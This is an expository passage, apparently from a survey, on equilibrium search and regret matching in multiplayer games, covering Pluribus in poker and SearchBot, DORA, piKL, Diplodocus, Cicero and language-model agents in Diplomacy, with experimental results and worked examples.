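Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one format, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against one copy of Pluribus. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. The table gives Pluribus's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Opponents | Hands | Winnings | Standard error |
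|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| One professional, both combined | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |

With a $100 big blind, 48 thousandths of a big blind is about $5 a hand. Facebook AI, which took part in the project, estimated that this was about $1,000 an hour. Luck affects poker results so much that 10,000 hands would normally show little about skill. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of each hand's luck, which cut the variance by a factor of about nine.

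Even so, the first result is only 1.9 standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm report a one-sided p-value of 0.028, and a two-sided test would give about 0.056. The evidence from the second format is somewhat stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Luck is unlikely to explain positive results in two separate experiments, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

Each player kept the same alias, so the professionals could track their opponents' habits, while Pluribus never adapted to theirs. Its win rate stayed fairly steady over 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that nobody found a weakness. However, the 13 professionals shared only 10,000 hands, which limited their time to find one.

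#### Winning without an equilibrium

Brown and Sandholm write that their algorithms "are not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium outside of two-player zero ...". They also doubt that an equilibrium would be the right target. In their example, the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but it can be rotated to any position, so players who each compute a different equilibrium will probably end up unevenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm's stated goal was therefore to beat people consistently.

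### Checking whether a search did harm

A search without a guarantee can make the strategies worse than the blueprint. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved the first conditional guarantee for three or more independent players. One player searches while the others keep the blueprint, and the measure is the largest gain that any player could get from a best response. The search can raise this by at most the sum of four amounts:

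- what the searching player could have gained within the subgame by best-responding to the blueprint
- how far the new strategy falls short of that best response
- how much more the opponents could earn within the subgame, by best-responding to the new strategy, than the blueprint gave them, added up over the opponents
- a limit on how much the players' total payoff can change, which is zero in poker when the house takes no fee.

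The third amount has to cover every opponent, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose an action lets the searching player take one chip from Bob and give it to Carol. The blueprint never uses this action, and everyone earns 0. A search might adopt it, since the searching player earns 0 either way. Bob would then lose a chip that he could keep by changing his own action. His best possible payoff would still be 0, so a check on Bob alone would miss the problem, which shows up only in Carol's extra chip. In a two-player game, any chip Bob loses goes to the searching player.

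Li and Huang tested several kinds of search in small poker games, counting a search as harmful if it raised the largest best-response gain by more than 0.02 antes. When search weighted hands by every player's past play, as Pluribus does, 20% of searches were harmful in three-player Kuhn poker, 36% in six-player Kuhn and 2% in three-player Leduc. Keeping the blueprint whenever the bound exceeded 0.02 blocked every harmful search. It also blocked many harmless ones, especially in three-player Kuhn, where it accepted only 43% of searches, compared with 87% in Leduc.

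With six players, the check took about 27 seconds, compared with almost three hours for the search. But the theorem assumes that the search runs to the end of the game, so it does not cover Pluribus when its search stops early. Li and Huang call this the main open problem.

### Is poker an easy case?

One explanation for these successes is that poker is only nominally a multiplayer game. Most hands quickly narrow to two players, the rules forbid collusion, and players gain little by helping a rival.

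Three-player poker hands often come down to two players in the first betting round. Abou Risk and Szafron had several programs play 1.2 million three-player hands against copies of themselves. One player folded in the first round in 52% of hands for Poki, 66% for the two-bucket program and 70% for the 16-bucket program. In six-player poker, most starting hands should be folded at once, according to the Pluribus supplement. Once two players remain, the money already in the pot is fixed, so their payoffs sum to a constant and CFR's guarantee applies to the rest of the hand.

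However, that guarantee depends on which cards the two remaining players are likely to hold, which depends on how all three played before the fold. Abou Risk and Szafron tried replacing their programs' play in common two-player situations with separately computed strategies. This raised the two-bucket program's average result from −47 to 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but lowered the 16-bucket program's from 57 to 49. The new strategies used rough assumptions about the players' cards, so this is not a clean test, but it does show that solving the two-player part separately is not enough to improve a good program. The Leduc results also show that folding does not bring play close to equilibrium in every poker game.

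Collusion could matter a great deal. In another of Abou Risk and Szafron's examples, three players each put in one chip and secretly choose heads or tails. If one player chooses differently, the other two split that player's chip. Otherwise everyone gets their chip back. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then earns 0 on average. If two players agree to always show heads, the third loses half a chip a round on average by choosing at random, but can avoid the loss by also showing heads. If the colluders instead toss a coin in secret each round and both copy it, the third player loses half a chip a round on average whichever side they choose.

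The Pluribus experiments do not measure the danger of collusion. The researchers asked the professionals not to collude and hid their identities from one another. The five copies of Pluribus could not team up against a human either, because they did not know who their opponents were and never adapted.

The evidence on helping rivals is weaker still. Without a house fee, a chip given to one opponent must come from someone else, and the player who helps usually loses it. Li and Huang's example shows that a player can in principle move chips from one opponent to another without losing any, but neither they nor Brown and Sandholm measured how often this is possible in full poker. In the Pluribus matches, everyone started each hand with $10,000, so nobody could build a lead and players had little reason to support a weak player against a strong one.

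## One-step regret matching search in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the main test of regret matching in games that mix cooperation and competition because its players, unlike poker players, usually need to help one another to do well. The test used the "no-press" version, which bans messages, so players can cooperate only through their moves.

### Why players need each other

The board is a map of Europe divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each of the seven powers starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Capturing centres lets a player build more units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. On each turn, every player writes an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. There are no dice or hidden cards.

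All units are equally strong, so a single attacker can't dislodge a defender without support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If France and Germany both order armies to Burgundy, France from Paris and Germany from Munich, the armies bounce, meaning neither enters. If France's army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Germany then needs Italy's help to keep France out. If Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the support fails and the armies bounce again.

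A unit can also support another player's unit, which is the main way to cooperate without messages. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *No Press Diplomacy* that 14.7% of the support orders in human no-press games went to another player's unit. Only 7.7% of those made the difference between success and failure, compared with 23.6% in games where players could talk privately. Players also use support orders as signals, for example to propose an alliance.

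A winner scores 1. In a draw, a common scoring rule divides the point in proportion to the squares of the players' centre counts, so three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres get about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The scores always sum to 1, but as in the three-player games discussed earlier, a constant total doesn't restore the Nash guarantee. Poker hands tend to shrink to two players, but Anthony and colleagues note that two-player situations are rare in Diplomacy and that alliances are crucial.

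### One turn of SearchBot

Gray and colleagues called their program SearchBot. Its blueprint is a neural network that imitates people. They trained it on 46,148 games from the website webdiplomacy.net, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. A second output of the network, the value estimate, predicts each player's final score from the position on the board. On each turn, the program does the following:

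1. It makes a shortlist for every power. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 10^14 combinations to choose from. SearchBot keeps only the combinations that the blueprint considers most likely, usually five per unit.
2. To evaluate a choice of actions for all seven powers, it carries out the orders and lets the blueprint play for everyone over the next two or three movement phases. The value estimate for the resulting position gives each player's payoff.
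3. It runs regret matching for all seven powers on these payoffs for 256 to 4,096 rounds. It uses the sampled version with linear weights and counts the latest round twice. A turn takes about 20 minutes in slow games and 2 minutes in fast ones.
4. It draws its own action from its strategy in the final round and discards the strategies it computed for the others.

The search policy can differ greatly from the blueprint. In a published example of the opening turn, the blueprint's most likely opening for France was the supported move to Burgundy, with a probability of 43%. After 512 rounds, the probability of this opening had fallen to 7%, and that of another opening had risen from 9% to 92%.

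### Where the theorem stops applying

Sampling, linear weights and the double-counted round all preserve regret matching's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, but other parts of the design fall outside it. With seven players, low regret ensures only that the joint distribution of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), while SearchBot acts on its own strategy alone. The shortlist may also omit a better action, and the payoffs depend on the blueprint's prediction of the rest of the game.

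Playing the final round's strategy would lose the guarantee even in a two-player zero-sum game. But Gray and colleagues argue that it is safe because the final strategy depends on random draws that opponents can't see, so an opponent effectively faces a mixture of the final strategies from all possible runs. They tested this on Diplomacy's first two turns, with 1,024 runs of 256 rounds each. The final strategies of a single run were 4 to 14 times as exploitable as that run's average strategies, but the mixture of final strategies over all the runs was a little over half as exploitable as one run's average strategies.

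This argument applies better to rivals than to allies. A player who wants to support SearchBot's attack has to guess which attack it will order, and that is harder when SearchBot is unpredictable. Exploitability doesn't measure this problem. The friends who choose separately at random between the ballet and the lecture often miss each other, even though they are in an exact equilibrium and so have zero exploitability.

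### Results against people

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net, winning 16, drawing 43 and losing 57. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players under the site's rating system, which adjusts for the strength of opponents.

The results varied with the power it played. The human averages come from past games on the site.

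| Power | Games | SearchBot | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 16 | 38.0% | 12.6% |
| Germany | 16 | 36.8% | 15.0% |
| Italy | 14 | 31.5% | 11.6% |
| Austria | 17 | 31.4% | 11.0% |
| France | 19 | 19.0% | 16.9% |
| Russia | 18 | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| Turkey | 16 | 14.6% | 18.2% |

Each of these scores has a standard error of 6 to 11 points, so the ordering is uncertain. Gray and colleagues point out that SearchBot did well with Austria, Germany and Italy, which people find hard to play because they are in the middle of the map and the player has to watch all the other powers.

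The overall result is nearly four standard errors above average, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But the program changed over the three months of games, as the researchers fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network. They also submitted SearchBot's draw offers by hand, following a set rule. Most of the games split the points for a draw equally among the survivors, whereas SearchBot had learned to maximise its sum-of-squares score. With sum-of-squares scoring, its result would have been 30.9%.

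### Which part did the work?

The games against people tested SearchBot as a whole, while games against other programs help to separate the effects of its parts. In each of these games, one copy of a program played against six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would score about 14.3%. DipNet, an earlier program by Paquette and colleagues, imitates human games without searching. BRBot uses SearchBot's blueprint and shortlist but does no regret matching. It picks the action with the highest average payoff, assuming that the other six powers will follow the blueprint.

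| One copy of | against six DipNets | against six blueprints | against six BRBots | against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 11.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Blueprint | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

Better imitation of people explains a small part of the improvement, since the blueprint scored 20.2% against six DipNets. Looking one turn ahead explains far more, because adding the simplest kind of search to the same blueprint, without an equilibrium solver, raised the score to 67.3%. SearchBot beat the blueprint's score by a wide margin even with a shortlist of two actions.

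Regret matching lowered the score against the older programs from 67.3% to 51.1%. This makes sense because BRBot's assumption about its opponents is almost exactly right when they are six copies of the blueprint, and DipNet plays in a similar way. SearchBot prepares for opponents who also choose well, so it passes up some chances to exploit those who don't.

The solver helps when the opponents search too. One SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%, and one BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11.1%. Each score is about three points from an equal share of 14.3%, a difference of between two and three standard errors. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can do arbitrarily badly against players other than those it was computed for, but BRBot's loss here was much milder.

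*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports a later test in which the ranking reversed. Each of the seven seats went to a program drawn at random from a pool of eight, and BRBot scored 16.1% and SearchBot 13.4%. A third program, which used much the same regret matching search as SearchBot but with newer networks, scored 31.3%. In that pool, the quality of the networks mattered far more than the choice between a best response and an equilibrium.

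BRBot never played the people on webdiplomacy.net, though that would have been the most informative comparison. Human players are neither copies of the blueprint nor equilibrium solvers, so either program might have done better against them. The 26.6% is therefore good evidence for searching on top of a model of human play, but it doesn't show how much regret matching added.

### Did regret matching find an equilibrium?

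Each player has only a short list of actions in the subgame, so researchers can measure how close the strategies come to a Nash equilibrium. Gray and colleagues did this for the turns of simulated games by adding up how much each of the seven players could gain by switching to its best shortlisted action. This total fell steadily as regret matching ran, so the average strategies approached a Nash equilibrium even though no theorem guarantees that they will. The blueprint, which imitates skilled human play, was only slightly less exploitable than choosing uniformly at random from 50 shortlisted actions. It was therefore easy to improve on by changing a single turn, which fits BRBot's success.

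An approximate equilibrium might still be of little use if several exist, because allies who compute their strategies separately may reach different equilibria and order supports that don't match each other's attacks. To check for this, the researchers averaged the strategies from two independent runs. The average was about as close to equilibrium as the strategies from a single run, which suggests that the runs found compatible solutions.

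However, both runs used the same blueprint network to choose the shortlists and estimate the payoffs, which may be enough to favour one equilibrium over another before the solver starts. The test therefore shows that copies of SearchBot can play together, but not whether a human ally would expect the same equilibrium.

Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues call this way of solving subgames "brittle" in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021). Their evidence comes from two other games. Regret matching stalled or diverged in a variant of Shapley's game, where learning tends to cycle, and it diverged in a six-player game with five actions each. But it did adequately in a resource-allocation game with three or four players, and in a ten-player game it found the only mixed equilibrium much faster than their own method did. These results show that the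 method's success in Diplomacy subgames doesn't guarantee success in other games, but they don't show that it fails in Diplomacy.

### An equilibrium for one turn is not an equilibrium of the game

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an equilibrium of the whole game from an equilibrium of a single stage. A stage equilibrium treats the turn as a complete game and takes the value of every resulting position as given. SearchBot bases those values on the assumption that everyone follows the blueprint from the next turn on, but SearchBot itself searches again on that turn.

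For example, suppose a surprise attack on an ally would raise a player's expected score by 0.05 this turn. If the blueprint predicts mild retaliation that lowers the score by 0.02, the solver computes a net gain of 0.03 and recommends the attack. If the real ally instead spends the rest of the game taking revenge, which lowers the score by 0.10, the attack is a mistake. More rounds of regret matching wouldn't correct it, because the error is in the payoffs.

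Nobody can compute exact best responses in the whole game, so Gray and colleagues estimated how exploitable SearchBot is in two ways. First, they used reinforcement learning to train an exploiter against six copies of a fixed opponent. SearchBot was too slow to be that opponent, needing at least a minute per turn even at its fastest settings, so they trained a network to imitate it and used that. The exploiter scored at least 42% against the imitation and at least 54% against the blueprint. Since the average score among seven players is 1/7, the exploitability averaged over the players is at least 0.28 for the imitation and 0.40 for the blueprint.

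The imitation is weaker than SearchBot, and the researchers think SearchBot is almost certainly much harder to exploit, though the experiment doesn't measure how much harder. An exploiter would average no more than an equal share against a program that played an equilibrium of the whole game, so 42% shows that the imitation, at least, is very far from an equilibrium.

In the second test, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, played 35 games against six copies of each program, five games for each power.

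| Opponent | Average human score |
|---|---|
| Six DipNets | 39.1% |
| Six blueprints | 22.5% |
| Six SearchBots | 5.7% |

For each power, the human players faced SearchBot last, after practising against the other two programs, and SearchBot used its fast settings. Both conditions should have favoured the humans, but against SearchBot they averaged 40% in their five games as France and scored nothing in the other 30.

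That total is equivalent to two outright wins in 35 games. If it did come from two wins, a 95% confidence interval for the humans' true score would run from about 1% to 19%, which includes an equal share. The experts didn't find a reliable way to beat SearchBot, but 35 games are too few to show that none exists. The trained exploiter had far more practice, although against an easier target.

#### Endgames

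SearchBot's worst mistakes came late in the game. When one power is about to reach 18 centres, the others need to stop fighting one another and block it. Gray and colleagues saw SearchBot sometimes keep attacking the players it needed as allies. They asked Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, to comment on seven of its games. His ratings ranged from 2 to 10 out of 10. The lowest was for a game in which SearchBot, playing as France, kept attacking Germany while another player went on to win. The highest was for a win as England that he called the best no-press game he had seen "in ages". He also thought SearchBot had successfully signalled an alliance with Turkey when playing as Russia, even though its search plans only one turn ahead.

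Gray and colleagues confirmed that some of the endgame failures occurred because the shortlist contained no action that could prevent the loss. A player with 15 units has roughly 10^21 combinations of orders, and the search considers about 75. Another possible cause is that the network has less data on late positions, which are more varied than early ones. They also suspect that the network predicts poorly how a player will behave after being attacked, because it receives only the current board and the most recent orders.

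## Equilibria that do not fit human play, and search anchored to human data

SearchBot relied on human games to shortlist orders and to estimate how a position would turn out. A program can instead learn to do both by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. In 2021, researchers at Facebook AI trained a Diplomacy program this way. It beat top human players at a two-player version of the game, but with seven players it did poorly among programs that play like people. Diplomacy seems to have many equilibria, and self-play had led to one that human-like players don't follow. To address this, later programs penalised strategies that stray too far from human play.

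### Equilibria that do not combine

The Lemonade Stand Game is a simple example of the problem. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a version in which three players each choose one of 12 spots around an island, numbered like a clock. If all three choose different spots, each earns the sum of the distances to the next stand on either side, in dollars, so stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock earn 4 + 4 = 8 dollars each. If two players share a spot, they earn 6 dollars each and the third earns 12.

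Even spacing, such as Alice at 12, Bob at 4 and Candy at 8, is an equilibrium. Alice earns 8 anywhere on the long stretch between Bob and Candy, 6 if she joins one of them and 4 if she moves to the short stretch. She can't gain by leaving 12, and by symmetry neither can the others gain by moving. Moving all three stands round by the same number of hours gives another equilibrium.

If each player computes one of these equilibria alone, Alice's might put her at 12, Bob's might put him at 1 and Candy's might put her at 2. Each then plays a strategy from an exact equilibrium, but Bob earns only 2, the lowest possible payoff, and could earn 10 by moving to 7 o'clock. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium.

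Players in such a game have to agree on an equilibrium as well as compute one. In competitions in 2009 and 2010, nine programs played the game for 100 rounds at a time. The most common way to cooperate was for two players to sit opposite each other, which leaves the third with a payoff of 6 wherever it goes. This happened in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second, compared with 22.9% for random play. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved had beaten a variety of sophisticated ones. Such a program is easy to cooperate with because the others always know where it will be.

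Allies in Diplomacy face the same difficulty on every turn, because they must agree on which unit attacks and which supports it. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium, but a player who follows one while their allies follow the other gets no benefit from the alliance.

### DORA: learning Diplomacy without human games

The program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained from scratch is called DORA. It has a proposal network, which suggests orders, and a value network, which estimates each player's final score from a position. Both start with random settings. DORA then plays games against itself, and on each turn it does the following:

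1. The proposal network supplies a shortlist of actions for every player.
2. Regret matching, in the same sampled form as in SearchBot, solves the turn as a complete game. The value network's estimates for the resulting positions serve as the payoffs.
3. The program looks for good actions that the shortlist lacks. It takes actions from a player's computed strategy and changes the orders of units around one random location. If the best of these variants would earn enough against the others' strategies, the program adds it to the shortlist and solves the game again.
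4. All players act on their computed strategies, except that they occasionally pick a random action from the shortlist.
5. The value network trains to predict the average payoffs under the computed strategies, and the proposal network trains to predict the strategies themselves.

This is Nash Q-learning with neural networks in place of tables, plus a search for new actions. The search matters because good actions can be very rare. In one position, France was doing well against all but two Austrian actions, and random sampling would find one of those two about once in a million tries.

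#### Two players

France vs. Austria is a popular Diplomacy variant that uses the full map but has only two powers, which makes it a two-player zero-sum game. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an exact version of their training loop, without neural networks, converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games.

DORA played 26 games against top players of the variant, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It scored 87%, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, although France usually wins only about a third of games between equally strong programs.

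DORA was still far from an equilibrium after training. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games. DORA's strength against people therefore didn't depend on reaching the equilibrium that the theorem guarantees.

#### Seven players

With seven players, Bakhtin and colleagues again tested one copy of each program among six copies of another (an equal share is 14.3%). They also trained a second program that started from networks that imitate people, and they kept its proposal network fixed during the training games.

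| One copy of | against six DipNets | against six SearchBots | against six DORAs | against six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Six DORAs decisively beat any single outside agent, but one DORA among six SearchBots scored less than an equal share. One DORA among six DipNets scored above an equal share, so it wasn't simply weak, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much in the same position.

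SearchBot and DORA each scored below 14.3% among six copies of the other. A difference in skill alone can't explain these results, because the stronger program would then have scored above 14.3%. The clearest evidence comes from two DORA runs trained by the same method with different random seeds. One copy of the first among six of the second scored 7.5%, and the reverse match gave 3.2%. The two runs had apparently converged to incompatible equilibria.

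In the two-player variant, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play approaches. With seven players, how well a strategy does depends on whether the others expect it. DORA's value network learned how positions turn out when all seven players play as DORA does, so its estimates can also be wrong when the others play like people.

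The human-started program did much better among human-like players, so the starting point influences which equilibrium training finds. But among six DORAs, it did as badly as DORAs from different runs did among each other.

### piKL: a penalty for straying from human play

The search method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, called piKL, builds human conventions into the solver itself. It starts from an anchor policy τ, a network that imitates people. Each simulated player then tries to maximise a modified payoff:

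U(π) = u(π) − λ × KL(π, τ).

π is the player's strategy, u(π) is its expected payoff against the others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far π is from τ. It is the sum of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions, and it is 0 when the two are the same. For a player who always picks action a, it equals ln(1/τ(a)), which is 0.7 if people choose that action half the time and 13.8 if they choose it once in a million.

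In each round, the player chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp((Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)),

where Q(a) is the action's average payoff so far and κ shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. In the long run this approaches τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the strategy that maximises the modified payoff for those values of Q. If λ is 0, the rule is ordinary Hedge, so piKL replaces regret matching with a version of Hedge that favours human actions.

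The table shows the long-run effect of λ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, as in Diplomacy. The second column is for an action that people choose 20% of the time and that earns 0.05 more than the only alternative. The last column gives the extra payoff at which an action that people choose once in a million times becomes as likely as one they almost always choose.

| λ | Probability of the better action | Extra payoff the rare action needs |
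|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.014 |

With λ = 0.1, the rare action can never catch up, because 1.38 is more than a whole game is worth.

Anchoring can also decide which equilibrium the players reach. The two colleagues who are looking for each other earn 2 each at the café and 1 each at the station, and regret matching from a uniform start sends both to the café. Suppose people in this city go to the station 90% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the modified game has only one equilibrium, in which each colleague goes to the station with probability of about 98%. Going to the station is the right choice for a program that has to find a person in this city. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to rule out meeting at the café, so the modified game also has an equilibrium there.

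#### What the theorems cover

In a game with any number of players, piKL keeps each player's average regret small when measured in modified payoffs, so the joint distribution of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the modified game.

The average strategy also stays near the anchor, because in the long run its KL divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible payoff divided by λ. This limit is loose. With payoffs of at most 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 10, so a player could always choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 times and still be within it.

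The average strategies approximate a Nash equilibrium of the original game only in two-player zero-sum games. The earlier proof still works there because averaging a player's strategies can't increase its average penalty. The approximation error is at most λ × ln(1/p), where p is the anchor's probability for its rarest action. If p is one in a million, this bound is 0.014 for λ = 0.001. For λ = 0.1 it is 1.38, which guarantees nothing. With seven players, the proof fails for piKL for the same reasons it fails for regret matching.

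#### Gains in strength and prediction

The researchers tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy with a one-turn search like SearchBot's and newer networks. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. DORA's network predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

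In the mixed pool of eight programs described earlier, piKL with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9%, while regret matching with the same networks scored 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The larger gain was that piKL played more like people without losing strength. In chess and Go, a similar penalty made search better than pure imitation at predicting human moves, but in Diplomacy it only matched imitation.

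### Diplodocus

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) made two main changes to DORA to produce Diplodocus. They replaced regret matching with piKL's anchored search on every turn, during both training and play, and they kept the anchor fixed throughout so that self-play couldn't drift away from human conventions.

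The search is a variant called DiL-piKL, in which each simulated player draws a random λ each round. A player with a high λ acts much like a typical person, and one with a low λ mostly maximises its score. During play, Diplodocus usually draws these values from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It therefore expects others to play roughly like humans and responds nearly optimally. On the first turn it uses λ = 0.01 for its own orders, which keeps it closer to human play and makes its openings more varied.

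In two-player zero-sum games, the current strategies of DiL-piKL converge to the unique equilibrium of the modified game, even when players see only sampled actions. Regret matching has no such guarantee for its current strategies.

#### The tournament

Four programs each played 50 anonymous games against six people. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts, and knew that each game included a program but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion. The table ranks everyone who played at least five games, using ratings that adjust for opponents and starting powers.

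| Player | Rank of 43 | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low differ in the values of λ used in training. The tournament shows that Diplodocus plays at an expert level. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, because the programs' scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

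DORA's 13% is about an equal share, and Diplodocus-High's score is nearly three standard errors higher. Because the two programs share most of their design, this gap is good evidence that anchoring matters when the other players are people.

The BRBot in this tournament was newer than the one that played against SearchBot. It had used reinforcement learning to learn a best response to a network that imitates people. Its score was only 3 or 4 points below Diplodocus's, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer against other programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. So a good model of human play and a strong response to it may account for most of Diplodocus's success against people, and the equilibrium search for a smaller part.

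### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines anchored search with a language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games.

On each turn, Cicero predicts what every other player will do by running DiL-piKL between itself and that player, with an anchor that takes account of their private conversation. It treats a promised action as more likely, but the prediction also depends on whether keeping the promise would benefit the player who made it. The planner then chooses intended actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to, and the language model writes messages that fit them. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would reveal too much.

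Other players may also be coordinating in conversations that Cicero can't see. Separate predictions for each player would miss this. To correct for it, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of actions from those predictions and gives more weight to combinations that are more probable under a joint model of all the players than under independent play.

Finally, Cicero picks the single action that maximizes its expected payoff against this joint prediction plus a small bonus for fitting its dialogue. It uses the solver to predict what people will do and then plays a best response, rather than its part of an equilibrium.

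Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know during the games that they were playing with a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five.

Wongkamjan and others (2024), cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication. This fits Cicero's design, which considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, not its effect on relationships later in the game.

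### Does anchoring import human weaknesses?

A program that stays close to human play might also copy human mistakes, but the penalty for departing from human play can be very small when the program chooses its own moves. With Diplodocus's usual λ of 0.0001, an action that people choose once in a million times needs an advantage of only 0.0014 to become as likely as one they almost always choose. Its shortlist also comes from a network trained through self-play, so it isn't limited to orders that the imitation network would suggest.

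In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, describes a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on. Players often treat this as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra said that it "really pushed the skill ceiling" of no-press Diplomacy. This is one person's impression, but it fits the tournament result, since a program that only copied people would be unlikely to finish above nearly all of them.

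The objection is stronger for cooperation. The value network learns from games in which all the simulated players stay fairly close to human conventions, so a plan that needs an ally to do something unfamiliar will look bad even if both players would gain from it. Similarly, the anchored colleagues keep meeting at the station although the café is better for both. A program can't change such a convention alone, so following it is sensible as long as the other players are people. In a game among programs, the anchor could exclude better equilibria for no benefit.

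Anchoring search to human data helps much less in two-player zero-sum games, where there are no conventions to match. For example, DORA beat top players of France vs. Austria without any human data.

### Language-model agents

Newer Diplomacy agents often rely on a language model for strategy as well as for messages. Some use an equilibrium solver during training instead of during play, and others don't use one at all.

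#### DipLLM

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL to produce training data for *DipLLM*, a language model that plays the no-press game. DipNet played games to provide positions, and piKL, anchored to DipNet, estimated how good each action was. The language model then learned to imitate the anchored strategy. It chooses orders one unit at a time, based on the orders it has already given, so it doesn't have to choose among the huge number of possible combinations.

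Both parts of the method were necessary. Against six DipNets, the complete program scored 29.4%. It scored 9.9% without the extra training, and 0.8% if it had the training but chose all its orders at once.

DipLLM runs no solver during play. In a pool of five programs, all without search, it scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Its win rate also stayed above an equal share against six Ciceros that did use search, and it took only 10–20% as long per turn. Xu and colleagues say it needed 1.5% of Cicero's training data, although they estimated Cicero's figure from its hardware use.

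These games tested Cicero without its messages, and DipLLM didn't play people, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better in the setting Cicero was built for. DipLLM still depends on an equilibrium solver for its training data. As with piKL, its theorem about approximating a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

#### Models without a solver

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets language models play the full game, including messages, from a written description of the board. The models get no special training and no equilibrium solver. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Larger models generally did better, but 6–14% of the orders were invalid.

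The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that pushed it to attack.

Negotiation didn't always help the stronger player. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored another model, Kimi-K2, in the version without messages, but with messages their scores were statistically indistinguishable. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations may make a model reluctant to take territory from its allies. All these scores are from games against a weak language model, so they don't show how the models would do against people or Cicero. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger.

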